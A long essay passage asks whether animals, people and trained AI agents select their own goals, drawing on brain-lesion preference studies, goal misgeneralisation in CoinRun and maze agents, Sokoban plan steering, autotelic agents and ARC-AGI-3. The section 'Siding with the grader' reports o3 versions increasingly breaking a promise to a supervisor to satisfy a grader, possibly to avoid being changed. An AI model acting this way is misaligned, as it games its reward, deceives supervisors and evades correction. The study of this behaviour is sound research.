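In 2007, Fellows and Farah asked patients to choose between pairs of foods, colours and famous people. Those with ventromedial frontal damage more often made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone who always picks the option with the higher value on a fixed scale would never choose this way. Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, used a stricter test from economics, which a set of choices passes only if the person could have been maximising some value. Patients with this damage were more likely to fail it.

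Henri-Bhargava and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 15 such patients, 8 patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 23 healthy people. Participants chose one item from each of 66 pairs of fruits, and did the same for vegetables, colours, landscapes and puppies. The ventromedial patients contradicted their own overall rankings more often than either other group. They did about as well as everyone else at judging which of two lines was longer or which of two men was older, so the format of the task wasn't the problem.

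These results seemed to show that the area holds the scale, and that people can't maximise value without it. But circular choices can have a simpler cause. Someone who slightly prefers A to C may sometimes pick C, and a researcher who asks only once will record the choices as circular. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, therefore asked the same questions many times. Participants chose between five artworks, five brands of chocolate bar and five gambles, and saw every pair 15 times.

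Yu and colleagues then tested whether each person could have been following a consistent ranking on every single choice, even if the ranking kept changing. If so, the choices must satisfy this condition for any three items:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Suppose someone picks A over B 80 per cent of the time, and B over C 80 per cent of the time. If her choices come from a mixture of consistent rankings, she must pick A over C at least 60 per cent of the time. If she does so only 40 per cent of the time, no such mixture can explain her choices.

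All 13 patients with ventromedial damage passed in all three categories. The few clear failures came from healthy people and from one patient with damage elsewhere. But in a separate set of pairs that everyone saw once, the ventromedial patients went against their own rankings in about 10 per cent of choices, compared with 6 per cent for healthy people. Yu and colleagues conclude that the damage makes preferences more variable but not irrational. That fits the view in *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of such studies, that the inconsistencies are small when they appear at all.

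The revised result weakens one of Beaudoin and Sloman's arguments, because people's preferences for chocolate and paintings are mostly transitive. Beaudoin and Sloman said that a common scale would make people's preferences transitive, and that this is "contrary to the facts". Their main claim survives, because a person may be unable to rank health against friendship without having circular preferences.

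Passing Yu and colleagues' test also doesn't show that someone has a common scale. A person who tossed a coin every time would pass, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1. The test also assumes that a person may use a different ranking for every choice, which is rather like drawing one juror at random each time from the jury in Hájek and Rabinowicz's theory. The participants had to choose one item from each pair and couldn't answer that neither was better. An experimenter could add a small-improvement test to detect incomparability. Offering options that serve different needs would also help, because a friend and a night's sleep may be harder to compare than two chocolate bars.

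### What separates an animal from a game agent

Some critics say that real goal selection requires incomparable options. If brains compare pain, hunger and shelter on one scale, these critics would have to say that neither the crab that leaves its shell nor the chess player who went to dinner selected a goal, because their options were comparable. The critics could reply that brains have no such scale, and the experiments don't rule that out. But it would be odd if people selected goals only because a hypothesis in neuroscience was false.

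A more promising question is what the scale is for. A family uses prices in pounds to compare housing, food and holidays, which it wants for other reasons. The war-game agent's 61 per cent differs because it measures progress towards the only thing the agent is set up to achieve.

Cabanac's thesis can be read in two ways. An animal may want food, warmth and safety separately and use pleasure to decide between them. Or it may want only pleasure, with eating and hiding as means to it, in which case it has one fixed objective, like a chess program. In *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*, people with ventromedial damage kept working for a food after they had eaten their fill of it, although they rated its pleasantness normally. How much they enjoyed the food didn't determine what they did. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they wanted only pleasure, but it may not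 tell us much about people without the damage.

A rough way to tell the two arrangements apart is to take one goal away and see whether any others remain. Someone who loses her appetite through illness still wants company. A hermit crab that has no shocks to avoid still prefers one kind of shell to another. If the engineers take away the war-game agent's goal of winning, it has no reason left to prefer the mine to the outpost or to do anything else.

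Machines can pass this test too. The simulated agent in the four rooms would pass, because if its designers removed the reward for water, it would still look for food, sleep and play. Critics who accept that a crab chooses between standing goals can't easily deny the same of this agent just because it adds up its rewards. OpenAI Five is an in-between case. Without the reward for winning, it would still have had a reward for destroying towers, so it had more than one thing to pursue. But its designers had added the tower reward to help it learn to win.

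## Experiments on what trained game agents pursue

OpenAI Five's designers rewarded it for destroying towers, but the finished program wasn't necessarily trying to collect that reward. During training, an action that leads to more reward than expected becomes more likely in similar situations. After training, the agent can play without receiving any reward, acting on the tendencies it learned. Those tendencies may amount to pursuing what the designers rewarded, or something else that usually accompanied it during training.

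Experiments on trained game agents are a problem for the reply that such an agent only ranks means to winning. People who give this reply often argue that because engineers trained the agent to win, winning must be the end that everything else serves. Researchers have tested this kind of inference by changing a game after training so that the agent can no longer get the reward by pursuing the things that used to come with it.

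### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places that the agents could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

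Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its score has to be compared with a baseline. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

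To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going. The *critic*, a part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates when the agent was beside the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. Training with a reward for coins had therefore produced one component that moved right and another that gave its highest estimates beside the wall.

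Another of their games is more directly about subgoals. The agent needed a key to open each chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless and the delay reduced its discounted reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

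The agent first pursued keys as a means to opening chests and kept pursuing them when they were no longer useful, much like an agent that keeps capturing mines when they no longer help it win. It may have come to treat keys as a final end, but it may also have been acting out of habit, like someone who drives to her old office on the first day of a new job. The agent had stopped learning by then, so it couldn't have given up the keys however useless they were. More training wouldn't settle which explanation is right either. If the agent then ignored spare keys, it might have learned that they were a poor means, or training might have replaced one end with another.

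Langosco and colleagues also tested a way of telling whether an agent is pursuing any goal. They compared how well two explanations fit its movements: that it was trying to reach a particular square, or that it was following a fixed rule for moving from each square. When an agent went to the place where its goal used to be, the first explanation had a probability of 0.9999. When an agent had memorised one route and moved at random everywhere else, that probability was 0.0674. By this measure, an agent with the wrong goal is still pursuing a goal, but the measure doesn't show whether it pursues that goal for its own sake.

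### A mouse with two goals

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to play a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents, for which the cheese had always been in the 5 by 5 squares in the top right corner during training. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

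Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the agent had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner. Using three distances, they correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4 per cent of cases, compared with 71.4 per cent if they always guessed that it would. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the outcome even after they controlled for the number of steps. An agent working out the quickest route would have no use for that distance, because it can't walk through walls. This agent seems to have been drawn to cheese that was close in a straight line.

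The researchers then examined a layer of the network that holds 128 grids of numbers, called channels, which correspond roughly to the layout of the maze. In 11 of them, the high values moved with the cheese. When the researchers replaced the values in those channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

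Changing one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the agent to a different part of the maze. But this didn't work for every location, and moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, so other parts of the network must also have encoded the cheese's position.

Neither the cheese nor the corner was a means to the other, so the agent was choosing between standing goals at each fork, although its designers had given it only one reward. The network may simply have two tendencies, the stronger of which wins, but the same may be true of a hermit crab that leaves its shell when a shock passes some threshold.

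### Reading and changing plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had trained on 250 million moves and had no built-in model of the game for looking ahead. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity where the agent would walk and which way it would push each box.

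The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plans in levels they built with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the first move of the long route at the start of that route. When they did this at the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts. In levels with two routes for a box, it pushed the box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Patterns from random probes succeeded in only 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of attempts, respectively.

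Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the method a Sokoban network uses. Some of the network's channels each represent pushing a box in one direction. The network extends a plan forwards from the box and backwards from the target. An obstacle produces negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over.

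The Sokoban agent is better evidence of subgoals than OpenAI Five. Raiman and colleagues could predict an attack from OpenAI Five's memory, while Bush and colleagues could change the Sokoban agent's plan and watch it carry out the new one. This agent represents where each box should go, revises this when a route is blocked, and acts on it.

None of this explains why the agent solves levels. The researchers changed its means but not its end, whatever that is, since it still put the boxes on the targets when it took the long way. The agent may represent a solved level as something to achieve, or training may have given it a tendency to connect boxes to targets, much as training gave the CoinRun agent a tendency to run right.

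### More varied training

One explanation for these results is that the training was too narrow. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins evenly over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that rare exceptions in training may not be enough to teach a mouse to seek the cheese rather than the corner. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze out of 1,000, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, and if it stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best average score, it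 may produce this mouse. If the cheese is then away from the corner in 90 per cent of new mazes, and the mouse loses more than 0.5 each time it ignores the cheese, its average score will be more than 0.45 below the best possible. The proof shows that training can produce such a mouse, but not how likely this is.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose continually choosing training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. For a mouse that goes to the corner instead of the cheese, those are the mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. They proved that an ideal version of this method prevents the agent from learning the wrong goal. In their experiments, existing methods based on it did better than standard training but sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal.

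Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked at how an agent's training history affects what it pursues. They trained agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and trained most of them again on a second object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, some in colours or shapes that it had never seen, and recorded which one it reached first. Their test of whether the choices were consistent was to give each object a score and assume that

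P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If an agent prefers A to B 73 per cent of the time and B to C 73 per cent of the time, each gap in score must be about 1, so the agent should prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time. Checking for this is a much stricter test than the one Yu and colleagues gave to people with brain damage. Brown and Young calculated scores from three quarters of the pairs, and those scores predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the rest.

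The agents had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had specified, since the reward had never ranked most of these objects against each other. After training on a second object, they were still somewhat drawn to features of the first, even when the two had nothing in common. An engineer who knew only the latest reward would therefore have wrongly predicted what these agents would pursue. The agents acquired their preferences in training and didn't choose them. All the agents used the same type of network in the same kind of maze, so these results may not hold for other networks or environments.

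### Siding with the grader

Highly varied training could also teach an agent to pursue the reward itself, because that strategy works in every game, including those where the coin has been moved and running right fails. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes agents more likely to learn to pursue reward. The CoinRun agent probably had no concept of reward, but a language model can learn how companies train models like it.

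Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from different stages of training, without safety training. They tested whether the model would do what its developers intended or what it believed the *grader*, the automated process that scores its work, would reward. The two usually agree, so the researchers made them conflict. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders valued finishing tasks. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

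| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers also tested preferences about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model chose the grader's preference more often as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed much less.

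This result suggests that training can make an agent represent what it is scored on and act accordingly, which critics of goal selection could welcome. But it doesn't show that reward is the model's final goal. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. Their test can't distinguish between these possibilities. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that could do equally well in training.

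### Capture the flag

In the experiments described so far, people wrote the reward. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) at the AI company DeepMind let the rewards evolve instead, in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in Quake III Arena, a three-dimensional shooting game. Two teams have five minutes to take each other's flag and carry it home, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their own base.

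Agents that were rewarded only for the result learned nothing, because a single result gives little information about thousands of actions. So the researchers gave each agent its own weights for 13 kinds of scoring event, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent. Each agent learned to increase this total:

Internal reward over a game = sum over all steps t of γᵗ × w(ρₜ)

Here ρₜ is the event at step t, w gives the agent's own weight for that event, and γ is the discount.

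A second process changed the reward weights. The researchers regularly compared agents by their estimated chances of beating each other. An agent that was too weak copied a stronger agent's network and reward weights, and copying occasionally raised or lowered a weight by 20 per cent. Each agent therefore learned to increase its internal reward, while selection favoured agents that won.

Early in the 450,000 games of training, the agents gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Later they reduced that weight and doubled both the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team score. Following a teammate became common halfway through training and then almost disappeared.

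The final agents won more often than strong human players. In games between teams of two, the agents captured an average of 16 more flags than the humans. Two professional games testers found a way to beat the agents consistently on one fixed map, but won only 25 per cent of games when the map kept changing.

Tagging an opponent had its own weight in the total that these agents learned to increase, so an agent that stopped to tag someone wasn't necessarily doing so in order to win. Winning explains why the agent inherited that weight from its predecessors, but that doesn't make winning what the agent was after. The sub-manager in Dayan and Hinton's maze was similarly rewarded for following orders, though here the arrangement covers the whole agent. The agents still didn't select their ends, since copying and random changes set the weights.

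### The comparison with evolution

Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about people. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people tend to care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible, probably because these goals are easier to learn from. A hungry animal knows within seconds whether it has found food, but it can't know how many grandchildren it will have until it is too late to change the number. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work which found that agents with limited experience or computing power often do better at the true objective if they train on a substitute.

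Natural selection had a single criterion, yet it produced people, who have many ends and sometimes adopt or give one up. A process with one criterion can therefore produce something that selects its ends. So the fact that engineers trained a game agent on a single objective doesn't rule out that the agent selects goals.

The argument requires only that reproductive success determined which variants spread. It holds even if, as one could object, evolution isn't trying to achieve anything and its criterion is only a metaphor. A better objection is that the same criterion also produced moss, which doesn't select goals. The comparison therefore removes a reason for denying that game agents select goals, but it gives no reason to think that any particular agent does.

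Evolution gave people bodies, appetites and an ability to learn, and much of what they care about comes from their later experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's behaviour directly, and the agent often stops learning when training ends, so it has little opportunity to acquire new ends or reconsider old ones. The capture-the-flag agents are closer to the evolutionary case, because selection changed their rewards and learning changed their behaviour.

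### Planning with the objective

Critics have a better answer if they look at how an agent makes decisions instead of how it was trained. Bush and colleagues contrast their Sokoban agent with MuZero, a game-playing program that uses *tree search*. Before each move, such a program simulates possible moves and what might follow, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and picks the move that leads to the best results.

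Such a program uses its objective every time it moves. If the engineers set it to count a loss as 1 and a win as −1, and reversed its estimates to match, it would start choosing moves that lead to a loss on its very next turn. The CoinRun agent would keep running right whatever the coin was worth, because nothing it does during play depends on the coin's value. It would have to be retrained to respond to a new value.

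People are more like the CoinRun agent in this respect, because they don't calculate how many descendants each option would give them when they choose what to eat. So the comparison with evolution isn't an objection to the reply when an agent searches with its objective. The agent with the mine and the outpost searches this way, so it is treating the mine as a means.

Many real systems are harder to classify. Most games are too long to search to the end, so programs rely on learned estimates of how good a position is, which can go wrong in the same way as the critic in CoinRun. A search that used that critic would have been very good at getting to the wall. If the war-game agent had learned to overrate mines, it would plan carefully to capture mines it didn't need, and its designers would still label the number it was maximising "chance of winning". The reply is stronger when the search reaches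 the end of the game, because the rules determine who has won, and weaker for OpenAI Five, whose network picked actions without this kind of search.

An agent can also learn to select goals without calculating what each one is worth. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) trained agents to decide when to work with a partner. In one game, an agent could earn a reward of 1 by going to certain corners of a grid, but only if its partner went to the same corner. It could also earn 0.2 by going to the centre alone. Travel time aside, the agent should choose a suitable corner when its partner has more than a 20 per cent chance of joining it. In the other game, agents collected apples, oranges and plums, some of which took two agents to pick.

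The agent had two layers. The lower one imitated recorded behaviour to learn how to reach each goal, and the upper one learned which goal to pursue through reinforcement. In the fruit game, more than 90 per cent of the goals it attempted were both rewarding and achievable, though it cooperated less than it should have when its partner wanted the same things. In the corner game, it sometimes went to a corner that its partner had no reason to visit.

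Training had shaped the upper layer to pick goals roughly as if it multiplied chances by rewards, though it didn't do that calculation. Collecting an apple isn't a means to collecting an orange, so an agent rewarded for both was choosing between standing goals, like the simulated agent in the four rooms. But Taylor-Davies and colleagues had fixed the set of goals and chosen which ones each agent was rewarded for. An agent rewarded only for apples could learn when to look for a partner, but it couldn't decide to care about plums instead.

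## Agents that are given no stated goal

The fruit-picking agents could decide when to look for a partner, but researchers had decided which fruit was worth collecting. Other agents receive no reward from the task and have to find something to do. If any program chooses its own goals, it is more likely to be one of these than one trained to win.

### Choosing what to practise

CURIOUS, the autotelic agent that Colas and colleagues built, sets practice goals for a simulated robot arm facing a table with two cubes. It can practise four types of goal: moving the gripper to a point in space, pushing a cube to a spot on the table, lifting a cube to a point in the air, and stacking one cube on the other.

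Before each attempt, the agent picks a type of goal and then a random target of that type, such as one spot on the table. A neural network takes the target and the current situation as input and moves the arm. The agent earns a reward of 0 when the arm has met the target and −1 when it hasn't. If the agent tried to stack the cubes but pushed one across the table instead, it can still learn from the failure by working out the reward it would have earned if the target had been the place where the cube ended up.

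A *bandit* picks the type of goal. The name comes from slot machines, and it means a rule that tries several options and favours those that have paid off. In CURIOUS, the pay-off is learning progress. The agent spends about a tenth of its attempts testing itself, and for each type of goal it calculates:

Learning progress = success rate in the latest tests − success rate in the same number of tests before those

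Chance of picking a type = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |its progress| / (sum of |progress| over all types)

Here N is the number of types, ε is the share of picks the agent makes at random, and the vertical bars mean absolute value. The table uses an ε of 0.2 and shows what happens when the agent is learning to push, and what happens if it then starts to forget how to reach.

| Type of goal | Progress | Chance of picking it | Progress while forgetting | Chance of picking it |
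|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0 | 5% | −0.4 | 45% |
| Push | 0.3 | 65% | 0.3 | 35% |
| Lift | 0.1 | 25% | 0.1 | 15% |
| Stack | 0 | 5% | 0 | 5% |

At first the agent has mastered reaching and can't stack at all, so it makes no progress on either and mostly practises pushing. Once it begins to fail at reaching, the rule makes it practise reaching again.

In one run that Colas and colleagues describe, the arm learned to reach, then to push, and later to lift and stack. They also shifted the agent's perception of one cube partway through training. CURIOUS recovered 95 per cent of its earlier performance after 43,000 attempts, while a version that picked goal types at random needed 78,000. CURIOUS also spent less practice on impossible goals, such as pushing cubes that were out of reach.

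### Whether learning progress is the real objective

A sceptic can say that learning progress is just a fixed objective at a higher level, as with Gershman's proposed agent. Colas and colleagues give this reading some support by writing that agents must select goals "to maximize their overall mastery" of the ones they can learn. Pushing a cube would then be a means to mastery, as the mine is a means to winning.

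But CURIOUS doesn't behave much like an agent trying to maximise learning progress. Such an agent would practise pushing nearly all the time in the first case above, not 65 per cent of the time. Because the rule counts a loss of skill the same as a gain, such an agent could also do well by letting its skills lapse and relearning them. Nothing in CURIOUS plans to do that. The bandit only reacts to past test results, and the network that moves the arm never receives a reward for learning progress. It seems more accurate to call learning progress a rule for dividing up practice time, and to attribute the aim of overall mastery to the designers.

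Removing the supposed objective gives a similar answer. The version of CURIOUS that picked types at random did not use learning progress, yet it still pursued each target and learned to reach it. Without the objective of winning, the war-game agent would have nothing to pursue. CURIOUS is therefore choosing between standing goals. If using a score disqualified it, most of the people who chose potions in the alchemy game would be disqualified too. But CURIOUS isn't choosing a final end, because the researchers defined the four types by hand, and the agent can't add a fifth or conclude that stacking cubes is pointless.

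Åström, Topp and Malec (2025), in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, removed more of the designers' input. Their agents ignored the environment's own reward and could take any observation as a goal, so nobody had to define types. The researchers compared three ways of picking goals: at random, by favouring places the agent had rarely visited, and by favouring goals of medium difficulty. The rule for medium difficulty gave each region of possible goals this weight:

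Weight = 1 / (|success rate − target rate| + 0.01)ⁿ

If the target rate is 0.5 and n is 1, a goal the agent reaches half the time has a weight of 100, and one it always reaches has a weight of about 2.

On a small grid beside a cliff, agents that picked goals at random, by novelty or by medium difficulty all found the best route slightly faster than an ordinary agent that learned from the reward. On a frozen lake, where the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time, picking goals at random or by novelty took two to three times as long as ordinary training to reach a similar level. Picking by medium difficulty did worse. Even perfect play often fails on slippery ice, so the agent's success rate on some goals stayed near the target after it had mastered them, and it kept practising them. In a third task, with two hills of different heights, the agents that picked their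 own goals reached the harder summit only now and then, while the ordinary agent reached it in two of eight runs.

Random goal selection is a problem for the sceptic, who can't point to a higher objective that the random draw serves. But it doesn't make a better case for saying that the agent chooses its own ends. As Covrigaru and Lindsay observed, a random generator could produce goals forever without seeming autonomous. An agent therefore appears either to have a fixed objective, because it picks goals by a fixed criterion, or to be picking at random, because it has no criterion. People can partly avoid this dilemma by revising the considerations they choose by, as when someone stops caring about salary, but none of these programs can revise its rule.

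Åström and colleagues also intend a person to supply the final goal. They train the agent so that a user can later tell it to reach any observation it might make in that environment. In their survey of autotelic agents, Colas and colleagues note that engineers can often turn an agent that follows outside goals into an autotelic one by moving the goal generator inside it. The same code can then count as an instruction or as the agent's own goal, depending on where one draws the agent's boundary. We can therefore learn from the word "autotelic" where goals come from while the program runs, but much less about whether the agent chose its ends.

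### Replacing a goal during a task

People also abandon goals halfway through. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, gives the example of the stormtrooper in *The Force Awakens* who changes sides after seeing something horrific, and stresses that the stormtrooper's objectives change, not only his plans. Aha uses the term *goal reasoning* for the process in which an agent keeps thinking about its goals and sometimes replaces them.

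In the simplest version, the agent carries out a plan and compares the actual results with the expected ones. If they differ, it looks for an explanation, forms a new goal in response, and then decides which of its pending goals to pursue.

Aha's group tested this on a small unmanned submarine with a mission to survey an area and return. When the submarine detected engine noise, it inferred that another vessel was nearby and carried on. When it also detected sonar pings, it inferred that a hostile vessel was searching for it, retreated to a safe point, and resumed the survey after the pings stopped. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in the water.

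This resembles Simon's interrupt. Unlike the language-model agent in *SAGA*, the submarine has a second need. It retreats in response to pings, whatever the prospects of the survey, so it would presumably retreat even if it had no survey to finish. Safety and the survey are therefore two standing goals. But the researchers wrote the rule that connects pings with retreat and gave retreat its high priority. Aha says that if an agent had a complete function from situations to goals, goal reasoning would reduce to looking up goals. The submarine's function is incomplete, but its response to pings is little more than such a lookup.

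A more elaborate program from the same group flew simulated fighter aircraft. It represented a goal as a set of preferred levels for several "desires", such as staying safe and disrupting the enemy's movements. It formulated new goals when its predictions failed or a better target appeared. Against a program that fighter pilots had helped to design, it won 165 of 200 battles and lost 5. This is strong evidence that changing goals during a task is useful. But switching to a better target to win a battle is still ranking subgoals, much like turning back from the mine when the outpost's defenders leave.

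None of these agents did what the stormtrooper did. Aha writes that most goal-reasoning agents follow their operator's commands, and that when they can't reach the operator, they may consider other objectives only if these fit the operator's intent. He also sees a need for "rebel agents" that could refuse a command, for example on ethical grounds. Such an agent would be closer to the stormtrooper, though a sceptic would ask whether it refused because of a higher rule its designers had written.

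### Games with a hidden aim

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small video games that come with no instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can use at most five keys, press an undo button or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". To finish a level, the player has to work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning.

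In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation lists four abilities that its games test: exploration, modelling how the game works, goal-setting, and planning and execution. It calls goal-setting "a cornerstone of autonomy" and writes that the agent must decide what to target based on "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". In a later post, it writes that the games reward "the ability to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear".

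The score measures how few actions an agent needs on its first encounter with a game:

Level score = (human baseline ÷ number of actions the agent took)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level on their first try, and a cap limits the credit for beating it. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the last has five times the weight of the first. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice the baseline number of actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47 per cent.

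Humans solved every game, partly because of how the Foundation selected the games. Ten people tried each candidate game, and the Foundation considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. A typical person would therefore not necessarily solve all 135.

In March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Scores then rose very quickly, and they depended heavily on the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. On the Standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. For November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's Standard score for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and gives the Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2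 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

| Model | Month in 2026 | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Official test at launch | 0.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Standard | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Provider Adapter | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Standard | 79% |

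ARC Prize's *Results* table lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent. It gives one score per model and does not name the setup. On the Provider Adapter setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Smaller systems that must run without internet access now score in the same range as the leading models do on the Standard setup. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won December's competition for these systems with 72.56 per cent.

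GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher in one setup than in the other because it could retain more of its earlier reasoning. This probably helped the model keep track of what it had learned about a game, but it seems unlikely to have given the model a stronger drive of its own. A higher score may therefore not be a sign of stronger drive.

### Discovering a goal and choosing one

At launch, the official test told each model, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." These agents therefore had a stated goal, but no description of what counted as winning.

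The game's code already specifies the goal that the agent isn't told, so the agent's guess about it can be wrong. Suppose an agent decides that the aim is to make the pattern on the left match the one on the right. If it does so and the level doesn't end, it has guessed wrong and should try something else. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* assessed two models' reasoning against a written strategy for each game. Nobody could write a similar answer key for choosing a career. A woman who chose music over law might come to regret her choice, but she could not have looked up the right answer.

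An agent that isn't told what to try still has to aim at something before it knows what winning is, and this takes skill. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. They test a hypothesis about a game's rules with a few actions, then record in a file whether they have confirmed it or ruled it out. Matching the two patterns is a subgoal because the agent aims at it to find out whether it wins the level, and drops it if it doesn't.

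Turning "win" into "make the patterns match" also looks like Richardson's specification, in which someone replaces a vague end with a more definite one. But the engineers of Aramis had to decide what would count as a good transport system, whereas the designers of an ARC-AGI-3 game decided what would count as winning before the agent started playing.

An agent can make some progress without forming a goal. In a preview competition in 2025, the winning program learned to predict which actions would change the picture on the screen. The Foundation says that both this program and the runner-up explored as much as they could to find a winning combination by chance. The winner scored 12.58 per cent and the runner-up 6.71 per cent. The scoring rule penalises such searches because they use many actions, so a high score is better evidence that an agent worked out what it had to do.

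The human tests include something closer to a choice of goals. Participants received $115 to $140 for a session and $5 for each game they solved. A few rushed through the games with little effort, often abandoning hard ones to attempt more of the easy ones. The Foundation attributed this to a misunderstanding of the payments and excluded those sessions. It may have been right, but some of these participants may have preferred an easy session to solving puzzles. The test gives no credit for such a preference. A player who spent the session making attractive patterns instead of trying to win would score zero, although she would have a better claim to have set her own goal than someone who found the win condition.

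In September, ARC Prize defined goal-setting more modestly, as identifying "target future states with only sparse rewards". It didn't mention intrinsic drive, and it described the games' goals as "closed-ended". This description fits the evidence better. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score shows that an AI agent can discover what an unfamiliar game requires, which few people expected in March, but it isn't evidence that the agent chose to care about winning. To test for that, an experimenter would need a game with no win condition, or with several endings that count equally, and would have to observe what the agent pursued and what it would give up to get it.

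### Language models left without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI 18 times in total, without assigning them a task. Each model had a lasting memory and operated in a continuous loop that fed the model's output back to it.

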